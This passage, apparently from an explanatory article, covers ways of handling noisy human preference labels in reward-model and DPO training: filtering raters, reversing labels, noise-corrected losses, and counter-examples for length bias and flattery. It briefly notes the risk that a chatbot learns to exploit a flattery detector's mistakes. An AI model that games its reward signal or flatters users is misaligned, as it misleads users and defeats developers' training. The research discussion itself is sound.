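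Their method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones, and they warn that it may fail when errors follow a pattern. In the length example, 44 of every 100 labels favour the shorter answer, all from careful raters. The other 56 include 20 from raters who always pick the longer answer. A filter that removed the less common choice would therefore delete only careful raters' labels and keep all 20 from the raters who always pick the longer answer.

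Removing pairs on which raters disagree is simpler, but it can discard a large share of the data. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues started with 350 creative-writing examples and kept only the 207 on which all three annotators agreed. That may be reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but a chatbot trained only on pairs that raters agree on would learn little about the requests on which people's tastes differ.

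Filtering out inconsistent raters does not require comparing them with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background, ideology and personality explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so this kind of filter may not disproportionately remove any one demographic group. However, it did change many of the majority verdicts.

Some researchers reverse suspicious labels instead of deleting them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest estimated preference improved a reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the labels that conflicted with a model's judgements, 25% of those in Anthropic's data and 20% of those in a summarising dataset. Models trained on the changed labels improved more than models trained on the original ones, which suggests the researchers corrected more mistakes than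 they introduced.

Reversing a label is riskier than deleting it, because if the rater was right, the reversed label favors the answer they correctly rejected. For example, a specialist may be the only rater to notice that a popular answer recommends a dangerous dose. The developer should have another specialist check such a label before reversing it.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method for correcting labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped. The method corrected between 27% and 85% of them, depending on how clear-cut the choice was, and 98% to 99% of the labels it reversed were wrong. No method tested could repair errors on close calls. The researchers tuned their method with clean data, so a developer would still need some trusted labels.

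### Training that tolerates mistakes

A developer can also keep all the labels and change how the model learns from them. Training works by reducing a penalty, called the loss, for predictions that don't match the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects the loss for a known flip rate:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss if A is better − e × loss if B is better] / (1 − 2e)

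This is the loss when the label is A. Over many labels, the correction cancels the average effect of the flips if they are random and the developer knows their rate. But the guide gives a flip rate of 5% to 20% for most real data, while Gao's team puts it at 20% to 40%, so a developer who relied on published figures could easily choose the wrong correction.

In *Unbiased Alignment*, Wang and colleagues propose a loss that still works if the developer overestimates the flip rate. It gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the reward model. If the rejected answer scores 4 points higher than the chosen one, ordinary training pushes the scores towards the label with a strength of 0.98. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the new loss pushes them with a strength of 0.05.

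In their experiments, the method raised the Llama model's win rate with DPO from 69.8% to 85.6% when they reversed 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data, and from 85.4% to 90.8% when they reversed none. The reversals were random, though, which is the kind of error the method was designed to handle.

Their proof that overestimating the flip rate does no harm assumes that every pair has one answer that all careful people would choose. Suppose instead that 70% of careful raters prefer A, 30% sincerely prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the preference that the corrected model would learn:

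p = (0.70 − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the model will learn that 83% of people prefer A. If the developer assumes 30%, the model will learn that everyone prefers A, even though the dataset still contains the minority's labels.

The correction would make a shared bias worse. In the length example, careful raters would prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time, but it gets only 44% of the labels. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 10% would lower that to 42.5%, even further from 55%.

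Newer methods let the flip rate vary with the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates it separately for each pair, but assumes that errors come from outside influences such as distraction or tampering, not from the rater's own judgement. This excludes errors made by a rater who carefully follows a misunderstood instruction. Labels alone also can't show whether raters chose longer answers because they were better or because choosing them was quick.

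If a relabelled sample has revealed a particular bias, the developer can correct it directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses extra training examples designed to counter specific biases. To counter a bias toward long answers, these could include pairs in which the longer answer only adds padding and the shorter one is marked as better. To reduce flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they warn that the chatbot might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.
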